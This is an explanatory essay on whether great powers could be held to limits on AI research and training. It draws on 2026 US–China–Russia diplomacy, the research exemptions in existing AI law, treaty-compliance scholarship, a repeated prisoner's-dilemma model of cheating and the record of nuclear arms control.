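# Can regulation of AI research be enforced against great powers, and do governments comply with the rules they write?

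## What would it mean to regulate AI research, and what have the great powers agreed so far?

Regulation of AI research means rules on how people may build artificial intelligence, rather than how they may sell or use it. Proposals range from a duty to report large experiments to a ban on any system more capable than its makers. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable general models, known as frontier AI, so a limit that either of them ignored would have little effect. Russia builds less, but it has the army, nuclear arsenal and diplomatic standing to resist pressure from the other two. All three are great powers, meaning states strong enough that no other state or court can readily compel them. Proposals to limit research usually assume that someone could hold such states to a limit, that governments obey the rules they adopt, and that the rule adopted resembles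 what its proposers intended.

The argument over the first of these assumptions began before large AI models existed. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, asked scientists to give up some lines of work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought checking compliance would be hard but not hopeless, and pointed to existing work on the biological weapons treaty. *Accelerating AI* (2010), by John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was much less hopeful. It argued that a government could not tell whether its rivals had stopped and that AI's military value would give them all a reason to continue, so the United States would do better to fund research into safe AI than to forbid the rest. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, surveyed the proposals then in circulation, including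 regulating research and giving up the technology, along with the worry that a project facing strict rules in one country could move to another. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person across most tasks.

The dispute has since drawn in the heads of AI laboratories. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown on safety grounds. ABC News (2026), in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, quoted him as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and reported that the same essay urged Washington to slow China's progress and keep US restrictions on chip sales. Chinese officials noticed the tension between asking for China's cooperation and trying to slow its progress.

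### Research, training and deployment

Research is the search for better methods. A researcher proposes a new way to arrange or train a neural network (a program that learns from data instead of following written rules), tests it on small models, and publishes the result or keeps it secret. Development here means the training run, in which a company feeds an enormous amount of data through one model on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform, counted in FLOP. Deployment begins when someone puts the finished model to use, either by selling access to it or by running it inside the company.

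Most AI law applies only at deployment. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts any system or model developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The legislators wrote in the preamble that they wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. Article 2 also exempts military and national-security systems. The Act does have one rule that applies during training. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The company may continue training after it sends the notice.

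China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make much the same distinction. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Providers that do serve the public are responsible for the legality of their training data, so these rules also affect some development work before release. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty, exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The United States signed the convention in September 2024, but neither China nor Russia has joined it.

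The American federal government came closest to regulating AI training in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order set no limit on the size of a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A limit on research would therefore need new law almost everywhere, and its drafters would have to decide which activity to limit. Many proposals focus on training runs. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and also bans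 research that would bring superintelligence closer.

The second prohibition makes sense because a cap on training alone weakens as methods improve, unless somebody keeps lowering it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, the requirement halves three times in two years, so a developer working under a fixed cap could then build what would earlier have needed eight times the cap. But enforcing a cap that also covers research means policing ideas, which leave much less evidence than a building full of chips.

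### Compliance, effectiveness, verification and enforcement

Suppose several states agree to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a long run might use 40% of that. A developer with 100,000 such chips gets 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A developer with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months.

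Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change that the rule causes. If a state's largest developer owns 5,000 chips and does not want to tie them all up for nineteen months, the state complies from the first day without changing anything, so the rule's effectiveness there is zero.

Suppose a state's laboratories had planned a run of 10^27 FLOP but stop at 2 × 10^26 because of the agreement. Their run is twice the limit, but five times smaller than it would have been without the rule. Counting violations would make this a failure and the poor state's inactivity a success, which is the wrong way round if the aim was to slow frontier AI. Much of the disagreement over whether treaties "work" comes from people using evidence about compliance to judge whether a treaty changed behavior, or the reverse.

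Verification is how the other parties find out about the oversized run, for instance from satellite pictures of a data centre's cooling equipment or from inspectors with access to records of chip use. Enforcement is what they do next. They may punish the offender, for instance by cutting off its supply of chips, or act to stop the run. Either can exist without the other. A state may know that its rival is cheating but have no response it is willing to use, or it may have many ways to respond but be unable to tell whether its rival is cheating.

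### No authority above the three

Within a country, courts and police can enforce a limit of this kind against a company. Between states, the nearest equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Such a decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. The United States, China and Russia are all permanent members, so each can veto any such measure against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. The other members cannot abolish the veto on their own, because an amendment to the Charter takes effect only once all five permanent members have ratified it.

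Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump restated their position when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their four-point declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. In it, the three commit themselves, "as permanent members of the United Nations Security Council", to reforming the UN. They also give the principle of state consent "paramount importance" and agree that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Croucher (2026) wrote more harshly in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the three men agree on little except that none of them should answer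 to courts, to treaty limits or to countries without a veto. The point about courts is close to what the presidents wrote, but the declaration contains nothing on treaty limits, so that part is Croucher's inference.

Because of the veto, the UN could not force a great power to obey a limit on AI, but that power might still comply. States keep many promises that nobody could force them to keep, because the promise suits them or because they want the other side to keep its promises too. A limit on AI would therefore depend on each power's own interest in the agreement, or on penalties that the other two were ready to impose.

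### What each power has, and what it says about limits

American companies lead at the frontier of AI, with the best chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, and they mostly keep the workings of their models secret. Trump says he resists regulation because it could let China overtake them. ABC News reported that he has repeatedly said the nation that leads in AI "wins". At the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

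Trump has not been wholly consistent, though. On the same day, he told NBC News that he and Xi both thought some guardrails, at least minimal ones, would be a good thing. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not got into definitions. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported the exchange, via Reuters, in *Trump* (2026). His remarks leave room for some future understanding, but they are weak evidence of a change of policy because his speech to the other leaders took the opposite position.

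China has no legal access to the most advanced American chips, but its companies have still made major advances, and they compete by releasing cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt. Its leaders say they support AI governance. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he asked that China and the United States coordinate to keep the technology under human control. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China's government called its talks with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

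Shared standards are much less restrictive than a limit on research, however, and Xi's reported appeals do not propose such a limit. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators also believe further American restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. A proposal to limit research would have to overcome that suspicion, because many Chinese readers would see it as another way of keeping China behind.

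Russia is the weakest of the three in frontier AI and depends increasingly on China. Putin and Xi pledged in May 2026 to deepen their cooperation on AI, including its military applications and global governance, and Moscow later said it hoped to run its flagship model on Chinese chips, according to Asia Society. Russia has also followed China into new forums. It was among 29 nations represented at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, as reported in *Russia and China seek to define global AI principles* (2026). The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian bloc that includes both countries, have also issued a declaration on AI cooperation. Its opening, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, invokes mutual trust, equality and consultation.

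Russia's record on binding limits is clearer than this language suggests. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Russian diplomats have long maintained that existing law on the conduct of war is enough. The Russian government has shown no sign of seeing a cap on AI as an advantage, although Russia's position in AI is weak and a cap would hold back the leaders while restricting Russia little.

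### What exists in December 2026

None of the arrangements in the table limits research or training. At most they are political commitments, which are public promises between governments without legal force. The table includes the three-power declaration for comparison.

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Published text? | Checks or penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | A few lines in each government's own statement | None announced |
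| US–China understanding on humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No sign of it | No | None announced |
| China–Russia–US declaration, November 2026 | No | Yes, four points, none on AI | None |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | No | Yes | Outside testing "where appropriate"; no penalties |

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. An earlier round, under Biden, had met in Geneva in 2024. The case for the new talks was modest from the start. Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talking would give Washington a useful view of China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press in September that a formal agreement might be near impossible but that the two presidents "do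 not need to go that far". Sacks thought it would be enough for them to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

On 20 September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. The American side excluded chip export controls from the talks. China had most consistently wanted to reopen those controls, and they were the subject on which either side might have traded something of value.

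Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced agreement on the channel and on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. The governments announced the result separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two announcements side by side, and they match in substance but differ in vocabulary. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue". The White House had also told reporters that both sides agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The difference is trivial, but it shows how quickly two accounts of one agreement diverge when there is no common text.

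The larger gap is in the channel's terms. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using it, or what notice each side would owe the other. Nearly two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Journalists have likened the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the hotline was somewhat better defined. Its 1963 memorandum was published, with an annex that specified the telegraph circuit and its route. A channel with no agreed threshold may still prove useful in a crisis. But neither side can break an undefined duty to notify, so the channel's record will be little evidence of whether China or the United States keeps its commitments on AI.

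The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but some analysts valued the working groups it set up as a way to keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In remarks on 10 November carried by ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has come to discussing the development stage with the other, but it concerns how to test a model, with no suggestion that a test might stop one.

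The understanding on military AI came out of the Shenzhen meeting, and the public knows of it through Bessent. He described it in more than one way on CNBC on 20 November, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no major military operation should start without human involvement. If a commander orders an attack and leaves a swarm of drones to choose its own targets, the order satisfies the second rule, but the drones' choices break the first. A written text would have to specify which rule the presidents meant.

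The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting says Xi called for human control of AI, but EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in it. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding compares poorly with the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower promise, and both governments included it in their published accounts of that meeting.

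Bessent defended the new understanding by saying it had "nothing to do with competition". That may well be why it was easy to reach. Few generals want to hand a major operation to a machine, so neither army gives up much by making the promise, whereas a cap on training would restrict something central to the two countries' competition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

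Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised outside testing of their models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

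## Do states keep the treaties they sign?

A treaty on AI would create legal obligations, which none of the 2026 agreements does. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) counted about 30,000 treaties in force, nine in ten of them between two states. Governments appear to keep most of their treaties, but a good record on easy promises is weak evidence about hard ones, and a cap on frontier AI would be a hard promise for the United States and China to keep. Lawyers and political scientists have argued since the early 1990s over how much the record proves.

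### The managerial school

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) is the best-known statement of the optimistic view. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes were American lawyers who had both served in government. They treated good compliance as an assumption, but their critics later described it as the school's central finding. Chayes and Chayes assumed it because they thought nobody could measure the general level of compliance. Anyone scoring Iraq, they pointed out, would have to weigh its invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

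They gave reasons for the assumption. Officials are busy and don't constantly reassess whether each treaty is worth keeping. Ministries follow the rules by default, and an official who proposes an open breach has to persuade everyone else. States can also refuse to sign a treaty, and they often bargain for years before signing, so the final text usually suits them reasonably well. Governments also take great care over the wording, which would be a waste of effort if they felt no obligation to follow it.

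Chayes and Chayes thought deliberate violations were rare and traced most breaches to other causes. One is ambiguity. The postwar trade agreement known as the GATT prohibited import quotas, so lawyers in the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own sales to America "voluntarily", and it was arguable whether that broke the rule. Another is lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met their duty to report what they consumed, and most of those that had not were developing countries without the staff to do it. The third is time. An industry may need years to change, so a state can look like a violator while it is on its way to complying. (Critics of the school usually describe this cause more loosely, as social or economic change outside a government's control.)

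If these are the main causes, punishment would do little good. The school instead recommends better procedures for settling disputes, money and technical help, more openness about what each state is doing, and persistent argument with the offender. Chayes and Chayes compared treaties to speed limits. American roads still function even though police tolerate driving at perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit.

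This comparison is a poor guide to a limit on AI. A treaty on ozone can survive many small breaches because the damage accumulates slowly, whereas one training run over the limit might produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent. Chayes and Chayes expected states to demand stricter compliance where more was at stake, although they noted that even security treaties had survived serious violations. Washington and Beijing could not easily claim that they lacked the capacity to control a data centre with 100,000 chips. Of the causes of non-compliance, ambiguity is the most likely to affect an AI treaty. The two versions of the 2026 understanding on military AI already permit different things, and "research that would bring superintelligence closer" would be harder to define than the terms of either version.

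### Easy treaties and deep ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high and that states rarely punished each other for breaches, but denied that high compliance showed punishment to be unnecessary. They gave the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid wrong notes by choosing easier pieces.

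States seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect everyone to break, so the treaties in force are mostly ones that the parties were able and willing to keep. This selection effect makes a high rate of compliance hard to interpret without a measure of how demanding the treaties are. Downs and colleagues proposed depth, meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers have to estimate what states would have done from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend before it, and either estimate is crude.

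A treaty can fail even when its members comply with it. In an extreme case that Chayes and Chayes mention in a footnote, the members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs and colleagues then looked for deep treaties that worked without enforcement and found few. They noted that most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Trade rules and their enforcement became stricter together over the decades. Under the GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), opened in 1995 with deeper commitments and a procedure that approves retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believed that governments would not have accepted the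 deeper commitments without the stronger procedure. That is plausible, although a growing desire for trade could have produced both.

The large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War are an awkward case for them, because those treaties were deep and contained no formal penalties. They answered that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai also concluded from their work that fear of punishment can help sustain an arms treaty even when the treaty specifies none.

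Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited the oil that a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water. Nobody could watch the captains, and discharges ran at between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 the member states required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance rose to almost 100%. Chayes and Chayes credited the change to a rule that port officials could easily check. Downs and colleagues pointed to the officials' power to detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because the visible equipment made violations easy to detect and detention made them expensive. But the ports were punishing shipping companies, so the case is better evidence that governments can jointly regulate an industry than that they can punish one another.

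Downs and colleagues also conceded that, in their judgment, changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. A government that comes to see a limit as good for itself needs little forcing. But they doubted that anyone knew how to bring about such changes on purpose.

### How much punishment a treaty needs

The argument about depth includes a model in which two states each set a tariff. Each state's leaders want to protect their own industries while the other state opens its market. Without a treaty, both charge a tariff of 100%. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same proportion. If one state cheats even slightly, the other punishes it by abandoning the treaty for a fixed number of periods, during which both tariffs return to 100%.

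Downs and colleagues gave the states in their model a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit worth 100 today is worth 95 if it comes one period later. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% then needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating, and deeper cuts need longer punishments. The longest possible punishment is to abandon the treaty for good, which game theorists call the grim strategy. Even that supports a cut of only 37.19%, so a treaty to halve tariffs would fail in this model.

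Deeper cuts need stronger punishment because the gain from cheating grows faster than the value of the treaty. In the quadratic approximation that Downs and colleagues gave in an appendix, the gain from one period of cheating rises with the square of the cut, while the value of the treaty rises roughly in proportion to the cut, at least while the cut is small. Going from 5% to 10% therefore quadruples the gain from cheating but only about doubles what a cheat stands to lose. This relationship between depth and punishment is more general than the figure of 37.19%, which depends on payoffs chosen for illustration and should not be applied to real tariffs, let alone to computing power.

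A simpler game makes that relationship easier to calculate. Dai described the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the model that had largely shaped work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In each period two states decide whether to keep a deal, and there are four possible payoffs:

- T, the temptation, goes to a state that cheats while the other complies.
- R, the reward, goes to each state when both comply.
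- P, the punishment, goes to each when neither complies.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a state that complies while the other cheats.

The payoffs rank T > R > P > S. In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would rather have R than P. Repetition can rescue the deal. Suppose that each state complies until the other cheats and then never cooperates again, and call the discount factor δ. A state that always complies receives

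R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats now receives T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second, which works out as

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the least patience that will hold the deal together. The table shows what happens to it as the payoffs change.

| T | R | P | Patience needed (δ) |
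|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 41 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 3 | −3 | 0.50 |

Take the second row, and a state with a discount factor of 0.6. Complying for ever is worth 3/0.4, or 7.5, while cheating is worth 9 + 0.6/0.4, or 10.5, so the state cheats. With a discount factor of 0.8, complying is worth 15 and cheating 13, so it complies. In the third row, the temptation is so large that the states in the tariff model, at 0.95, would only just keep the deal. The last row adds a sanction that lowers the cheat's later payoffs from 1 to −3, and the patience required falls back to 0.50. (S does not affect the condition, provided it stays lowest.)

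Compliance is harder to sustain when detection is slow. If a state that cheats collects T for k periods before anyone notices, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the second row, a three-period delay raises the required patience, δ, from 0.75 to about 0.91.

For AI, the most important question is whether the payoffs follow this pattern. People who disagree about whether states would keep an AI treaty often disagree about T, the payoff from cheating. The calculation assumes that a cheat falls back to P once the other side responds. But suppose a state could use one secret training run to gain a permanent lead, worth 4 in every later period. That is more than the 3 it gets from complying, so it would cheat however patient it was. Trump's view that the leading nation in AI "wins" comes close to this. Suppose instead that leaders believe an uncontrolled system would endanger its own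 makers, so that cheating brings 2 while mutual restraint brings 3. Neither side would then gain by cheating on a partner that complies, and the treaty would mainly serve to assure each side that the other sees the same danger. Downs and colleagues admitted that their argument "fizzles" if most of the treaties that matter are of this second kind.

Simmons calls a treaty self-enforcing when the parties punish breaches themselves, by withdrawing benefits or trusting the offender less. But reputation is a rather unreliable sanction. A government may want to look cooperative abroad and tough at home, and its conduct in one field need not affect its reputation in another. Reputation also has little effect where other states cannot see the behaviour.

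Simmons also distinguished what a government gives up to enter an agreement from what it loses by breaking one. A president who uses up political support to get a treaty through a legislature gives other states some evidence of being serious. The US–China understandings of 2026 gave very little such evidence, because neither president had to give up much to announce them.

### Separating the treaty from the kind of state that signs it

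The selection problem also arises in statistical studies, and the most instructive test concerns currency rules. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter forbids members to restrict payments for ordinary trade without the Fund's approval. Members can wait to accept this obligation, so researchers can compare those that have accepted it with those that have not. Beth Simmons made this comparison in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) and found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she accounted for economic conditions that might have pushed them to do so.

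Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the states that accepted the obligation were already the most likely to comply. Since 1960, the Fund had advised its members to remove their restrictions first, as far as possible, and to accept the obligation once they did not expect to need them again.

Suppose 10% of accepting states restrict payments and 60% of the others do, a gap of 50 percentage points. If only 15% of the accepting states had restrictions just before they accepted, the commitment can hardly explain more than a small part of that gap. A researcher can adjust for visible differences such as growth or currency reserves, but no dataset records a finance minister's determination to keep markets open. Von Stein therefore estimated the decisions to accept and to restrict together, allowing for hidden influences on both, and most of the treaty's apparent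 effect disappeared.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, and that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about the hidden influences. When they matched accepting states with similar ones that had not accepted, they again found a sizeable effect, close to the original estimate. Matching has the opposite weakness, since it can only pair states on measured characteristics. In her 2010 review, Simmons wrote that the available methods "involve trade-offs and are highly imperfect". That seems a fair verdict on this exchange, in which three researchers used much the same evidence and disagreed about whether the treaty had any effect.

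The same difficulty affects the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, because many of them never wanted any. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined each was to make such commitments. After adjusting for this, they found that states that had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is among the better statistical evidence that a security treaty can restrain its members, although a state's general willingness to join treaties is an imperfect measure of its interest in nuclear weapons.

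### What 224 studies found

A team led by Steven Hoffman of the Global Strategy Lab, a research centre in Canada, tried to combine all the statistical work on treaties. They first published their plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), which described searches of ten research databases and one dissertation database up to July 2014. It defined the determinants of health broadly enough to include war, trade, finance and human rights. To qualify, a study had to measure the effect of an international law on countries. Two people would screen each title and abstract separately, pairs of reviewers would read the full articles, and the team would rate each study for bias.

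*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, takes its title from its main result. Hoffman later told readers of Democracy Without Borders that the team had gone through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that met its criteria. The paper pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

Trade and finance treaties were the exception and consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian law, the sea and security, the team found no measurable benefit on average. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reported that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies associated it with more child labour, while they associated the GATT with less. Poirier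 and Hoffman suggested that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them. But the child labour finding deserves more caution than the trade result, because nearly every country has joined the children's convention and researchers have almost no non-members to compare with its members.

The team also tested four features of treaty design in treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, had better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This supports Downs and colleagues and fits poorly with the managerial school's strong emphasis on transparency.

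Penalties may not be the only reason that treaties with penalties work better, because governments are more willing to accept them when they already mean to comply. Penalties could also discourage the states that a treaty most needs from joining. Transparency may matter when somebody is prepared to act on the information, even if it does little by itself.

Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signature found larger effects than studies that measured it from the later stages of ratification and entry into force. Hoffman's team took this to mean that treaties work more by socialising governments during negotiations than through legal force. But selection would produce much the same pattern. If governments sign when their policy is already changing, their behaviour will improve around the date of signature whether or not the treaty contributed.

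The way the team scored results is also a problem. The 2016 plan was to measure the size of each effect by dividing the difference between groups by the normal spread of the outcome. Poirier and Hoffman report that the team instead converted results to Z-statistics, which ordinarily means dividing an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that cut some harm by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.2, would score 5, while one that cut it by 20 points, with a standard error of 10, would score only 2. A high score is therefore better evidence that an effect exists than that it is large. An average that researchers cannot distinguish from zero may mean that the treaties don't work or that there are too few good studies, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties have been "insufficiently studied".

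Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater reached a similar view of environmental treaties. In a *Nature* commentary published after talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, they argued that most environmental treaties had not been effective and described a pattern of many meetings and little result, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. The commentary adds informed opinion but no new measurements.

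The success of trade treaties is probably the most useful finding for AI, and the repeated game may explain it. If one country raises its tariffs, its partner can raise its own the next month, and exporters on both sides lose sales. Human rights treaties can't be enforced this way, since a government cannot sensibly punish another's cruelty by mistreating its own citizens. A limit on AI would resemble a trade treaty in that each power could answer a breach by resuming its own large training runs, but this retaliation would also bring back the danger the treaty was meant to remove.

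### Three states among nearly two hundred

Statistical studies of treaties usually give each country equal weight, so Luxembourg counts for as much as China. The United States, China and Russia make up less than 2% of the world's states. All three could behave quite differently from the rest without changing the average much.

Hoffman's review is also limited as evidence about great powers because it covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the main nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Such research can cover the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty permits the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to keep nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that it restrained states that had promised not to have them. American pressure also contributed. Chayes and Chayes credit it with ending programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s that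 could have supplied material for a bomb. By analogy, the great powers might be able to hold other countries to a limit on AI, but this evidence doesn't show whether they would accept one themselves.

Powerful states also have more say over what a treaty contains. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) found that dominant states spur the creation of treaties, but they can also stop them. Chayes and Chayes recount how a new American administration rejected the result of more than ten years of talks on the law of the sea. Treaties should therefore suit powerful states unusually well, which makes their compliance even weaker evidence of restraint than a small state's.

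The finding on enforcement also applies poorly to great powers because sanctions tend to work best against countries that are economically vulnerable and politically weak. Downs and colleagues attribute this point to the managerial school and do not dispute it. The WTO, their best example of enforcement growing stronger as agreements deepen, lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

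Domestic pressure might substitute for foreign penalties in some countries. Simmons describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which people were more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it broke international law. She also describes Dai's theory that treaty bodies give voters information they can use to punish their governments. Either mechanism might work in the United States if enough voters cared about a limit on AI research, but Chinese and Russian leaders have much less to fear from elections.

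Shared ties to third countries may also matter. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* finds that two-country agreements on defence cooperation, such as joint exercises and the sharing of secrets, produce more cooperation when the partners have many other partners in common. The United States and China have few such partners in common, and their militaries treat each other as rivals.

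Some of the statistical evidence is more favourable to an agreement among the United States, China and Russia, which would be about as small as a multilateral treaty can be. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because having to satisfy more governments weakens the text. Downs and colleagues similarly suggested that a few states willing to accept deep commitments might achieve more than a large membership with shallow ones. But Downs and colleagues had in mind small groups of states unlikely to want to cheat, whereas these three would be included because of their power.

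## Have the United States, Russia and China kept limits on their own weapons and technology?

The three governments' own records are more direct evidence of how they would act under a limit on AI. The United States and Russia have accepted limits on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons since the 1960s. China has accepted fewer and has never agreed to a ceiling on its nuclear arsenal, so much of the evidence about China comes from trade and the environment.

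### Limits that held

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promised to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has held such a test since. Each could monitor the others with its own satellites, sensors and intercepts, known as national technical means. A bomb set off in the open air releases radioactive debris that a rival's aircraft can collect far away. The treaty also forbade underground tests that leaked radioactive material across borders, and some tests broke this rule. The American and Soviet governments complained to each other about the leaks, but neither left the treaty.

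The treaty restricted their weapons designers less than it might seem, because it allowed underground tests, and both countries went on to carry out hundreds. China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

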